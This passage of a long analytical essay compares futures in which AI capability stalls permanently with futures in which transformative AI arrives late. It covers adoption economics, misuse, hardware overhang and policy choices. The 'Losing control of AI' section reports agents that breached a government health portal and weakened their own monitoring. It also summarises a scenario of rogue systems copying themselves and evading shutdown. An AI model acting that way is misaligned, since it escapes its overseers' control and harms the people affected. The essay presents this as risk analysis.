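| 2028 | 5% | 0.2 points |
| 2036 | 17% | 0.5 points |
| 2045 | 50% | 0.9 points |
| 2052 | 77% | 0.6 points |
| 2060 | 93% | 0.2 points |
| 2070 | 99% | under 0.1 points |

AI adds most to growth in 2045, 17 years after its last improvement in 2028. An economist who saw only the 2045 growth figures might wrongly think AI was taking off. By 2070, AI has made the economy richer but no longer makes it grow faster.

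History offers examples of both the delay and the fading. The economist Paul Krugman accepts electrification as a good model of a slow payoff, but he wants equal weight given to the productivity boom from information technology in the 1990s and 2000s, which ended disappointingly early. Computers kept improving afterward, so saturation can't fully explain why the boom ended. Because a boom can end well before a technology stops improving, a fading boost is also poor evidence of a ceiling.

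### When the frontier creeps or jumps

In the slow climb, the follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget stays 10 points behind, which is eight years of progress at 1.25 points a year. The lag in time depends partly on how fast the leader improves, so today's four-month lag between open and closed models could become several years in a slow climb even if the gap in ability stayed the same. Followers who copy or hire from the leader would shorten the lag. Pilz and colleagues also note that the largest investors have historically raised their spending much faster than everyone else and have become reluctant to publish their methods, both of which lengthen the lag.

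The Government Office for Science made similar assumptions in its scenarios for 2030. In "Transformation Economy", where progress continues, open-weight models trail the leading models by about 18 months and two American companies hold nearly all the market. In the two scenarios where progress slows, the gap narrows and prices stay affordable. Scenarios can't confirm the mechanism, but the experts behind these evidently found it plausible.

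A long stall follows the fixed-frontier pattern until someone finds a new method. During the stall, followers catch up, prices fall, and by the 2050s offices and hospitals have reorganised around AI at level 60. Pilz and colleagues expect that when an advance first unlocks a new kind of ability, probably only large investors will be able to use it, and they may briefly have a monopoly. That prediction would be weaker after thirty years of falling chip prices, because many firms could afford the training run. The leader would then keep its advantage roughly until rivals learned the method. In the "Decentralised mayhem" ending of CFG's Plateau scenario, the lead lasts four months, because rivals hire the leading company's researchers and learn how it made the breakthrough.

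When new AI arrived after the long stall, users would face a second upheaval. By 2058 a typical accounting firm might employ people whose whole job is to check AI output, with software, contracts and training built around those checks. If the new AI no longer needed checking, the firm would have to dismantle the arrangement that made the old AI useful. In the slow climb, it would reorganize in smaller steps, perhaps several times in one working life. Under a lasting ceiling, it would need to adapt only once, and a trainee's skills could last a career.

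### Whether to install now or wait

A firm planning ten years ahead can install an AI system that costs 100, including the work of fitting it into the business, and yields 30 a year. Installing it now nets 10 × 30 − 100, or 200. Waiting three years leaves seven years of use and nets 110. If nothing better ever comes, the firm should install the system at once.

Suppose that a system twice as good, also costing 100, will arrive in year three. A firm that waits for it earns 60 a year for seven years and nets 320 after paying for the system. A firm that installs now and replaces the system in year three earns 90 before the switch and 420 after it, pays 200 for the two systems, and nets 310.

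| Choice | Nothing better comes | Better system in year three |
|---|---|---|
| Install now and keep | 200 | 200 |
| Install now, then replace | not possible | 310 |
| Wait three years | 110 | 320 |

The firm does best by waiting, so the prospect of better AI delays its use of the AI it could already buy. Waiting is better by only 10, though. It saves one purchase of 100 but gives up 30 a year, so it beats installing now and replacing later only if the better system is less than three years and four months away.

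For waiting to be the better choice, the new system's arrival also has to be nearly certain. Let *c* be the chance that it arrives in year three, and suppose a firm that waits will buy the old system if the new one doesn't arrive. Waiting is then worth 110 + 210*c* on average, and installing now is worth 200 + 110*c*, so waiting is better only when *c* is above 90%. In a long stall with a 3% yearly chance of a breakthrough, the chance within three years is about 9%, which makes waiting worth about 128 and installing about 210. The firm should therefore install now, as it would under a lasting ceiling.

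The cost of retraining staff changes the threshold. If each new system also required 50 worth of training and reorganisation, waiting would be the better choice once *c* passed 60%. If instead the better system worked with the old arrangements at no extra cost, as new models often do when a firm rents AI over the internet, installing now would net 90 + 420 − 100, or 410, and the prospect of improvement would be a reason to install sooner. The choice depends on how much of the first investment remains useful after the upgrade, which firms rarely know in advance.

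A fixed frontier also gives firms a reason to wait, because prices fall. If the price of the first system halved every year, a firm would net 200 by installing it at once, 220 by waiting one year and 215 by waiting two. The saving from each further year of waiting shrinks as the price falls, so this kind of delay soon ends. In their guide, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that many people in the 1990s put off buying a computer until it was cheaper, and meanwhile learned to use the internet at work or at a friend's house. They think people no longer get that time to adjust, because new AI reaches everyone at once and people have to keep deciding whether to use it.

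Waiting for better AI probably slows adoption most when progress is fast and upgrades are disruptive. The slow climb gains less than four points in three years, which is unlikely to double what a system yields. In the late-arrival branch, waiting would therefore slow adoption mainly near the end, once a breakthrough had been demonstrated and products were a year or two away.

### Countries that invent and countries that adopt

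The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom Narayanan and Kapoor name as an influence, argues that lasting economic leadership has gone more to countries that spread a general-purpose technology through many industries than to those that led in inventing it. In his account, the United States pulled ahead in the decades around 1900 because it trained large numbers of engineers who could mechanise ordinary manufacturing, even though Germany was stronger in chemicals.

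Under a lasting ceiling, Ding's argument would apply fully, because there would be nothing left to invent at the frontier and every country could get the same models. The Government Office for Science takes a similar view of its slowed futures. Once developers turn to products and compete on price, China's energy supply and manufacturing capacity matter more. In "Open Frontier", Chinese systems become the default outside the United States and Europe.

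If frontier AI later improved sharply, an inventor's lead would matter again, at least for a while. That lead might go to a country that had kept an expensive research programme running through the stall, and a government that had cut its programme to pay for adoption could regret it. Yet the country that had adopted AI most widely would have the data, trained staff and computers to use the new AI first. We can't tell from Ding's cases which advantage would be larger, because those technologies could not help with their own adoption.

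### Whether slow diffusion outlasts an arrival

If diffusion always takes decades, ordinary life might differ little between the branches for a long time, even after transformative AI exists. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this position. They argue that the limits lie outside AI and that better technical design would not remove them. Regulation slows adoption, organisations never write down some of what they know, and no society would allow rapid experiments on people. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety restricted how far each round of testing could go beyond the last, whereas AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself for a few hours.

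Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* attributes the disagreement to different views of where progress happens. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor argue that research advances through feedback from real use. If they are right, slow adoption would also slow frontier research, and little use of AI in the 2030s would delay the next advance.

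*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes a different step. It grants that effects may come gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The debate was still open in May 2026, when *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) treated whether AI is normal as the fundamental question. The revenue that Cloutier and colleagues report shows that adoption can be very fast in software, where a failed attempt does little damage and a test can catch it. It is weaker evidence about adoption in hospitals and courts.

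In all the historical cases, people had to install, learn and organise the technology themselves. AI held at a useful but limited level would be much like those technologies, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest under a lasting ceiling. AI past the transformative threshold might redesign factories, write training courses and draft applications to regulators. Patients in a drug trial would still take as long to recover, and a parliament might still take years to change a law, but much of the remaining delay could disappear. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

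## How the risks differ

The barriers that slow AI's spread apply mostly to careful users. A hospital may wait years before it trusts a new system, while a fraudster can rent the same system without anyone's approval. Harms can therefore arrive before benefits even if capabilities stop improving, and weaker AI does not necessarily make the world safer.

### Losing control of AI

People lose control of AI when systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can stop them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a leading laboratory, divides this risk into two kinds. State hazard comes from having AI of a given capability in the world, and it builds up with every month of use. Step hazard comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances, not how fast.

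Under a lasting ceiling, step hazard ends with the last advance. A late arrival only postpones it, because developers still have to take every step between today's AI and the transformative threshold. Delay alone adds years of state hazard, but it helps if people use the time for safety research. In the scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a year of such research at a laboratory's usual pace cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. Gan fitted that figure to the AI Futures Project's judgments, so it illustrates the mechanism but is not a measurement.

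State hazard continues under a ceiling. AI's capability limits it, but firms can keep running more copies and giving them access to more sensitive systems. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed a series of cases in which its own agents had misbehaved. One breached an Australian government health portal, and others weakened the monitoring meant to catch them. The direct damage was small, but the cases show that AI can act outside its operators' control without being able to take over the world.

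It is uncertain how much worse the risks could get if AI stopped improving. In the Government Office for Science's two scenarios of slowed progress, AI has the same capability score in 2030, but security is very different. In "Slow Burn", agents surprise their operators by deleting emails. In "Open Frontier", rogue systems coordinate many copies of themselves, gather resources and evade shutdown. AI that stayed at that level could cause anything from a nuisance to a serious emergency.

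The two late-arrival paths also differ. According to a summary by 80,000 Hours, Ord argues that if progress is gradual, as in the slow climb, people close to the threshold will be able to see the danger just by looking at what existing systems can do. In the long stall, people would spend thirty years with AI whose faults they know well, and might reasonably conclude that their methods of supervision work. But those methods would never have been tested on a system far more capable than any before it.

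### Misuse against a fixed target

When the frontier stops advancing, followers catch up, and criminals and hostile states eventually get the same tools as everyone else. But defenders know what capabilities they have to defend against. Suppose a country's software contains 1,000 flaws that AI at the ceiling can find, and defenders fix 30% of those that remain each year. After ten years, 28 are left. If the frontier kept advancing and better AI exposed another 100 flaws a year, the number would never fall below about 230.

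A lasting capability ceiling gives defenders a fixed target but still leaves them with a dangerous period at the start. In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, shipped emergency fixes for two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that security researchers had found with the help of AI models. Word leaked early, and several large sites limited access because they feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before the fixes were in place. In the following days, researchers saw attacks on decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

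Recovery from an attack can also depend on developers releasing stronger AI, which may never happen. In the "Decentralised mayhem" ending by CFG, automated hacking overwhelms smaller companies, retailers and municipal governments. They recover partly because closed-model developers release more powerful systems that specialise in defence, though customers resent having to buy them. Under a lasting ceiling, nobody could sell them a more powerful system, so they would have to rely on better habits, more computing power and the same AI as their attackers.

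A moving frontier can favour defence if defenders reach each capability level first. In the slow climb, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget is eight years behind. If the leader let banks and software companies use its best model early, they would have several years to find the flaws that a criminal group's model could eventually find. That advantage disappears under a ceiling, or in a slow climb if the leader publishes its models or a thief copies them.

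Biology is a harder case, because people can't patch their bodies as they patch software. CFG's "A bright winter" avoids an AI-designed bioweapon partly because specialised models still can't simulate certain viral mutations accurately. If a lasting ceiling lay above the level at which AI gives real help to an attacker, the risk of misuse would keep growing after capability stopped rising, because the tools would get cheaper and more groups could use them. As an invented example, suppose that ten groups in the world could cause a disastrous outbreak and each had a 0.01% chance of doing so in a given year. The combined chance would be about 0.1% a year. With 10,000 such groups and no better defences, it would be about 63%.

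### Lost jobs and failed investments

An investment bust could happen in either branch and may not do lasting damage. In "Slow Burn", a market correction in 2028 squeezes credit and ruins many start-ups, but Britain avoids a recession and the market has mostly recovered by 2030. CFG's investors also begin to return within about a year.

If AI stops improving, job losses could last longer, and AI might not produce enough wealth to make up for them. Suppose AI can do a $50,000 job for $45,000. The employer saves $5,000 a year. If the worker's next job pays $35,000, she loses $15,000 a year, so even taxing away the whole saving would not fully compensate her. If the AI cost only $500, the employer would save $49,500, enough to compensate her more than three times over.

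This problem should be worst in the first years after the frontier stops advancing, because the price of a fixed capability keeps falling. It could persist in jobs where people have to check everything the AI does, because the checkers' wages wouldn't fall with the price of chips. The Government Office for Science describes a similar problem with more capable AI in its "Transformation Economy" scenario, where only half of the people AI replaces find new work, and the fall in their spending cancels almost all of the expected growth.

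A late arrival would bring repeated upheavals, each costing workers more than the last because they would have fewer working years left to recover the cost of retraining. Someone who started work at 22 in 2028 would be 54 if transformative AI arrived in 2060.

In the late-arrival branch, much greater wealth is still possible, though a particular person might not share in it. Governments would also have had decades to build systems of income support. Under a ceiling, those systems would have to be funded from ordinary economic growth plus whatever a one-time productivity gain adds.

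### Who holds power, and for how long

Governments can watch their citizens without transformative AI. In "Open Frontier", many surveillance, intelligence and targeting processes take seconds instead of hours, and countries that rely on Chinese systems become dependent on China for their security. Under a lasting ceiling, such arrangements could become permanent. A government's opponents would have AI too, but not its police, access to telephone networks or data centres.

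Suppose an authoritarian government without AI has a 4% chance of falling in any year, and AI surveillance lowers this to 1%. Its chance of lasting fifty years rises from 13% to about 61%. Such a government is a danger in the late-arrival branch too, because it would be more likely to still be in power when transformative AI arrives and could then use it to make its rule permanent.

Late arrival also gives more time for the leading companies and governments to change. In his essay for Forethought, Ord thinks there may be different leading AI companies even by 2035, perhaps because a burst bubble has eliminated those that overextended themselves. He also thinks public feeling about AI could be very strong by then, especially if unemployment has reached double digits. By 2060, the firms and governments that people worry about today might have no say, though their successors may be no better.

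A temporary lead is worth more when the final advance is faster. 80,000 Hours reports Ord's view that when progress is steady, a laboratory one year behind stays about one year behind. If progress accelerates sharply because AI starts improving itself, the first laboratory to get there could become many effective years ahead. A late arrival could therefore end decades of fairly even competition in a few months.

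### A late breakthrough with cheap chips

A long stall in AI progress makes a later sharp acceleration more likely because cheap chips accumulate in the meantime, a buildup often called a hardware overhang.

In the main scenario that Gan models in both papers, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts in every field, and research speed rises with the square root of the computing power devoted to it. If a laboratory found the missing method after thirty years in which chips improved 1.2-fold a year, the same budget would buy about 237 times as much computing power. Research would start out about 15 times as fast, and the 18 months would shrink to about two, leaving parliaments little time for debate.

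The same thing happens on a smaller scale during an agreed pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. After two years of a pause in which computing power doubles every six months, a secret project could catch up in less than six months. That leaves its rival less time to detect the project and respond, so preventing cheating requires more monitoring. In Gan's example, the two countries can keep a voluntary agreement going for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. The model covers pauses lasting months or years, whereas a stall lasting decades would involve different governments and probably different rivals.

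The main reply is that developers don't have to use all their extra chips to go faster. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a laboratory that starts a year late and then follows the same path it would have followed at full speed. Because its computing power has quadrupled, capability research takes one eighth of the total instead of half, and the laboratory can use the difference for safety. In Gan's scenario, learning about safety first and then following the usual path leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. After the thirty-year stall, the laboratory could follow the old path with about 0.2% of its computing power.

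Cheap chips let a cautious developer put nearly everything into safety, but they also let a reckless one ignore safety and still move quickly. Gan's deadline allows only a year's delay because a rival might catch up, and after a long stall there could be dozens of rivals. A large stock of chips is therefore much less worrying if governments control who can use it, or if the first developer has enough of a lead to slow down.

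There are also practical reasons to expect a smaller jump. Chips wear out, and investors who had waited decades for better AI might have stopped building data centres long before it arrived. Hardware designed for the old method might work poorly with the new one. However, thirty years of safety research might not apply to a system that works differently. Gan finds that a promise to limit both risk and delay becomes harder to keep when early safety knowledge loses its value.

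### What waiting adds up to

People would also face dangers unrelated to AI. Suppose these dangers have a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. Over 40 years of waiting for transformative AI, the total chance is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4%. Over 200 years under a lasting ceiling, it is about 18%.

The 0.1% is an assumption. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year. Almost all of the 0.1% would therefore have to come from human activities such as war and engineered disease.

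Transformative AI might itself cause a catastrophe, so the totals don't show that a ceiling is more dangerous. Suppose it arrives after 40 years, has a chance *r* of causing an irreversible catastrophe on arrival, and otherwise removes all the other dangers. The chance of getting through 200 years is then 0.999⁴⁰ × (1 − *r*), compared with 0.999²⁰⁰ under a ceiling. The two are equal when *r* is 1 − 0.999¹⁶⁰, or about 15%. Late arrival is safer only if *r* is below this break-even value, which the table gives for other assumptions.

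| Period considered | AI removes the other dangers | AI halves the other dangers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 15% | 8% |
| 1,000 years | 62% | 38% |

Gan uses two of the AI Futures Project's estimates of the chance of catastrophe, 75% at full speed and about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, and also tries 25%. All three are above the 200-year figures, so someone who accepted any of them would consider the ceiling safer over that period. Over 1,000 years, someone who accepted 40% would prefer the late arrival if AI removed the other dangers, and would be almost indifferent if it halved them. Someone who thought AI would make war or engineered disease more likely would prefer the ceiling however long the period.

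The table also assumes that people never get better at avoiding other catastrophes without transformative AI. If the yearly risk fell by 1% a year, the total risk from year 40 onwards would be only about 6.5%, however long humanity lasted. The late arrival would then be worse for any *r* above that, even over a million years.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that the risk from new technology may rise and then decline as a society grows wealthier, because richer people value safety more relative to extra consumption. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, Aschenbrenner uses this to argue that stopping growth would leave humanity stuck at a dangerous level of risk, while continued growth would get it past the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this by imagining a disaster that returns the world to 1924. People might face less risk at first, but they would have to live through the nuclear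 standoffs again. A revised version of their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

Their argument concerns technology as a whole, and they say it doesn't settle what happens when one technology speeds up and the rest don't. If only AI hit a ceiling, medicine and energy could keep improving and incomes could keep rising, so society might still grow safer. They also consider dangers that come from developing a technology, much like Gan's step hazard. If each development is a separate gamble with fixed odds, its timing doesn't change the total risk, but never doing it avoids the gamble. On that assumption, the late-arrival branch includes the gamble on transformative AI and the lasting-ceiling branch does not.

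Bostrom reaches a much more favourable view of arrival by counting only the interests of people alive now. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under a ceiling, most people alive now would be dead by 2200 anyway, so a catastrophe then hardly affects the calculation. In the online post of the paper, he notes that he set aside the perspective of minimising the risk to humanity as a whole.

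Olle Häggström, a mathematician whose interests the paper counts, rejects its conclusion. In *Full speed ahead*, he writes that he is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he is 65. He calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe

A lasting ceiling might be a disaster even if nobody died of it. Bostrom's widely used definition of existential risk covers both human extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for desirable development. He includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning close to the greatest productivity and control over nature achievable.

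*Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, an online forum essay, applies this idea to AI and argues that people probably can't settle other star systems or protect themselves from every natural disaster without advanced AI. Compared with a civilisation that realised half its potential, one that realised a tiny fraction would then have lost almost as much as one that died out.

How much a lasting ceiling would matter depends on how much AI the best futures require. The essay covers AI agents that can at least plan and understand their strategic situation, which the strongest agents of 2026 may come close to doing. AI capped well above that minimum might still speed up medicine and engineering over several centuries. A ceiling on AI is a permanent stagnation in Bostrom's sense only if it also blocks the other routes to technological maturity, such as biotechnology that improves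 human thinking.

The philosopher William MacAskill treats stagnation as a serious long-term risk in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He points out that a 10% chance of stagnation lasting 10,000 years, with a 90% chance of it lasting a couple of centuries, gives an expected length of more than 1,000 years. If the shorter case lasts 200 years, 1,000 of the 1,180 expected years come from the 10% chance, so his argument depends on how likely the very long stagnation is. MacAskill accepts that a single country could end stagnation by restarting research, but worries that a uniform global culture or a shrinking population might stop any country from doing so.

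*Democratising Risk* objects that defining existential risk by lost value ties the field to the values of a particular group. Many people would consider a healthy, peaceful world without star travel a success. Supporters of this broader definition can reply that future people might also value the lost possibilities, although nobody can ask them.

The number of people who could live in such a world depends on its yearly risk of final catastrophe. With eight billion people alive at a time, each living 80 years, a world with a 0.1% yearly risk would last 1,000 years on average and contain about 100 billion further lives. With a yearly risk of one in 870,000, it would last 870,000 years on average and contain about 87 trillion. Treating a ceiling as nearly equivalent to extinction is much easier to defend in the first case than in the second.

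An apparent ceiling on AI capabilities is less final than extinction, because people living with stalled progress in 2100 could still find a way past it.

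## Which decisions depend on the difference

A planner who expects AI progress to stall can ignore *q*, the probability that a slow future ends in arrival, whenever she would make the same choice in both branches. The table applies this test to seven decisions a government might face during a stall.

| Decision | If transformative AI comes in 2060 | If it never comes |
|---|---|---|
| Fix software flaws that existing AI can find | Now | Now |
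| Test AI products before hospitals and police forces use them | Yes | Yes |
| Set up income support for workers whom AI displaces | Yes | Yes |
| Train researchers to control much stronger AI | Yes, well in advance | Hardly at all |
| Negotiate a treaty that limits training runs | Yes, before a breakthrough | No |
| Pay for a national search for new AI methods | Perhaps, to avoid relying on another country's breakthrough | No more than for other basic research |
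| Train people for careers in checking AI output | Short courses | Long courses |

The first three decisions are the same in both branches because they concern AI that already exists. The next three depend on the branch because they concern AI that nobody has built yet. The last concerns existing AI, but it also depends on the branch because the answer changes with how long that AI will remain the best available.

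### Work that takes years to pay off

In his Forethought essay, Ord argues that people who work on AI risk probably undervalue projects that take five years or more to produce results. His examples include founding a research field or an organisation, writing a book, doing a PhD, rising through a government department, and training students in AI safety or governance. Most of these do less good than quicker options if people count only the next three years, but their effects can compound over longer periods. In 2009 Ord helped found Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and 17 years later more than 10,000 people had joined. Ten years ago, the researcher Allan Dafoe was still trying to start the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

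Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to go from first plan to real influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time once they account for AI timelines.

The 80% chance that transformative AI does not come first includes futures in which it never comes. Including those futures makes no difference to the value of a book on pandemics. But if a book is useful only to people preparing for transformative AI, a 20% chance that the AI never comes would cut the book's value from 80% to 60%.

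A lasting ceiling would also affect the other projects on Ord's list to different degrees. Giving What We Can would lose nothing, and an official who had risen through a ministry would still have influence. AI governance would still need to address surveillance, fraud and medical software. Research on supervising systems far more capable than their supervisors would become nearly useless, although the people trained to do it could test ordinary products instead.

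Ord also asks people to consider how different the world will be if AI takes longer. The nine years before his essay included a pandemic, the invasion of Ukraine and growing American isolation, and he expects as much change in the next nine. He advises people to be more open to plans that would not work today, less keen on plans fitted to present circumstances, and slower to compromise their values to please whoever now runs companies and governments. He also suggests spending less time on daily AI news. Most of this advice holds under a ceiling too, since governments and companies would still change. The exception concerns plans built closely around today's AI technology, which would stay useful for decades under a ceiling but become obsolete after a late breakthrough.

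Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045. Outreach to students, support for candidates for junior political office and an AI safety community in China all look more valuable if the date is later. Shares in today's leading AI companies look less valuable, because a crash or a rival has more time to ruin them. Full automation arrives in all three futures, so the note doesn't cover a lasting ceiling. A ceiling would probably be even worse for those shares, since rivals would catch up. The political candidates could still rise to higher office under a ceiling and make laws about the AI that exists.

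### A choice that a merged branch can't settle

Suppose a foundation is sure that AI progress will be slow and has one grant to make. Training safety researchers is worth 10 if transformative AI arrives late and 0 if a ceiling lasts. Helping schools, courts and hospitals adapt to today's AI is worth 2 if arrival is late, because much of the work will need redoing, and 8 under a ceiling. The average values are

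training = 10*q*

adapting = 2*q* + 8(1 − *q*) = 8 − 6*q*

Training is better when 10*q* is greater than 8 − 6*q*, that is, when *q* is above one half. A scenario set with a single slow branch gives no value for *q*, so it can't show which choice is better.

The three invented forecasters all gave 2050 as their median but split the other half of their probability differently between late arrival and a lasting ceiling, which shows how much the difference matters.

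| Arrival after 2050 | Never | *q* | Training | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 100% | 10 | 2 |
| 30% | 20% | 60% | 6 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 40% | 20% | 2 | 6.8 |

The first two forecasters would train researchers, and the third would help institutions adapt. The threshold also depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. Safety researchers would be of some use even under a ceiling, since existing agents already misbehave. If their work in that case were worth 3, training researchers would be the better choice whenever *q* was above about 38%.

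The foundation could also split the money. If value rises in proportion to spending, putting 37.5% into training and the rest into adapting yields 5 in either branch. This protects against the worst case, but the forecaster at 60% gives up 1 of the 6 she expected from training alone, and the forecaster at 20% gives up 1.8 of the 6.8 expected from adapting alone. The first few researchers would probably do more good than the last few, which is another reason to split the money.

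### The costs of preparing too early

The RAND Corporation's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* examines the common argument that underpreparing for AGI is worse than overpreparing. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, people may use dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and regulation may be chaotic. If it arrives in 2050, the only apparent downside of having started in the 2020s is that governments invested early in technical staff, testing and monitoring, which would be useful anyway.

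RAND also gives the case against precaution. Money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones. Premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, obstruct open-source developers and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued because of them. Taken to extremes, the argument for precaution could justify almost any amount of it, because someone can always point to a possible catastrophe.

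The RAND report separates policies that are useful in many futures from policies that depend on when transformative AI arrives. The first group includes expertise inside government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking their progress, and forums for international coordination. RAND expects these to be worth having whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050, or through an entirely different method. The second group includes strict near-term safety requirements, which are based on an early arrival, and waiting to see what happens to jobs, which is based on a later one.

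These cases do not include "never", and adding it changes some of the results. Under a ceiling, governments would still buy and regulate AI, so expertise and testing would keep much of their value, but tracking the frontier would lose most of its value after a few decades without progress. RAND also recommends steady support for AI research and infrastructure whatever the timeline, because research programmes take years to mature and are expensive to stop and restart. That is good advice for someone unsure whether arrival will come in 2035 or 2060. Under a ceiling, money spent on pursuing stronger AI would produce little, though new chips and trained scientists would still be useful elsewhere.

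### Commitments that are hard to undo

Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reprints a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who has built AI systems for the government. Sullivan and Feldman describe eight possible worlds, based on whether AI progresses to superintelligence or stays "bounded and jagged", whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier.

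Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely and ask which policies work in several worlds, which the government could reverse, and which would do damage if the guess proved wrong. If superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman think the United States might have to consider a new Manhattan Project. If AI is bounded, they would have it put more effort into spreading American systems at home and abroad.

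"Bounded" here means that progress hits limits "at least for a while", so the four bounded worlds include both the long stall and the lasting ceiling. The advice to concentrate on spreading existing systems fits a lasting ceiling better than a long stall. In a long stall, a country that followed it too completely could dismantle research teams it would want back in 2058.

Treaties are harder to reverse than budgets. The scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, includes a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", which puts each power's data centres at risk if the deal fails. That risk might be reasonable if it delays superintelligence until developers can make it safe. If AI has a lasting ceiling below superintelligence, there would be nothing to delay, yet hospitals and banks would depend on data centres that a foreign government was ready to destroy. A strict limit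 on capability would also prevent anyone from finding out that the ceiling existed, because no developer could train a system strong enough to reach it.

Laws written on the assumption that AI has a lasting capability ceiling could cause trouble in the late-arrival branch. A rule that a licensed doctor must check every AI diagnosis suits a system whose faults are well known. After thirty years, medical schools, insurers and professional bodies would have organised around the rule and would have reasons to defend it, even if a new system made fewer mistakes than doctors.

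Governments could also find it hard to rebuild a safety institute they had closed during a plateau, because its staff would find other jobs and the next generation would train for something else. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock warn that governments that wait to build capacity until the risks and benefits are unmistakable will probably miss the chance for proportionate action.

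Forecasters can also lose public trust quickly. Ord writes that when a forecaster names a year, most people hear it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". He expected some of this in 2027, because many people had heard of the scenario *AI 2027* and much of the press had reported it as a firm prediction. Even a reasonable median year has about an even chance of bringing such complaints.

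Missed forecasts would do more damage in the late-arrival branch. If a ceiling lasts, people lose nothing by ignoring old warnings about superintelligence, but if a breakthrough comes in 2058, the public may remember three decades of missed dates just when the warnings become urgent. Forecasters could reduce the damage by giving *p* and the conditional arrival date separately, because a year without a breakthrough would not refute such a forecast. But that also makes it harder to hold them to account.

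### What it costs to keep both options open

Lawmakers can limit how long a mistaken law lasts by including a sunset clause, which ends the law on a fixed date unless they renew it. Under a ceiling, an unnecessary law could then lapse without anyone having to prove that the ceiling was permanent. But a necessary law could lapse too. Suppose a safety law from 2028 comes up for renewal every ten years, with an 80% chance of renewal at each vote during a stall. If the breakthrough comes at the end of 2058, after three votes, the chance that the law is still in force is 0.8³, or about 51%.

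A safety institute could shrink to a skeleton staff during a stall instead of closing. Suppose, as an invented example, that a full institute costs 10 a year and a skeleton staff costs 2. The avoidable harm from a breakthrough would be 300 with no institute, 100 with a skeleton staff and 60 with a full one. If *q* is the probability of the late-arrival branch, and a breakthrough has a 3% chance of happening each year in that branch, the average yearly cost is the staffing bill plus *q* × 3% × the harm.

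| *q* | Close the institute | Keep a skeleton staff | Keep it at full size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 | 2.6 | 10.4 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 3.5 | 10.9 |
| 80% | 7.2 | 4.4 | 11.4 |

The skeleton staff is the cheapest choice once *q* is above one third, provided the staff are useful when they are needed. If they had spent thirty years on an obsolete kind of AI and could reduce the harm only from 300 to 250, closing the institute would be cheaper at any value of *q*. A standby institute therefore needs money for exercises and for following new research, as well as for salaries. Under a ceiling, taxpayers would keep paying for all of this without any benefit.

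A policy can take effect when an agreed event occurs instead of on a set date. For example, a law could require outside inspection only of systems that pass some capability threshold. If AI capabilities hit a lasting ceiling below that threshold, the law would impose little burden beyond the testing needed to apply it.

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes different triggers for different kinds of policy. Security measures should respond to capabilities as soon as someone demonstrates them, even before a product is on sale. Help for workers can respond to visible job losses and wage changes, but governments have to create the programs first, because unemployment insurance and retraining schemes take years to legislate and set up.

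RAND is cautious about automatic "trip wires". AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people dispute their importance when AI reaches them. RAND therefore prefers triggers that make officials reassess their plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or largely automating more than half of AI research.

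Both examples are signs that AI is arriving sooner than expected. A trigger for planning around a ceiling is harder to write, because a ceiling could hold for decades without any event to mark it. Officials could instead schedule reviews, say every ten years, and look for evidence of whether a technical limit or a lack of effort is holding back progress.

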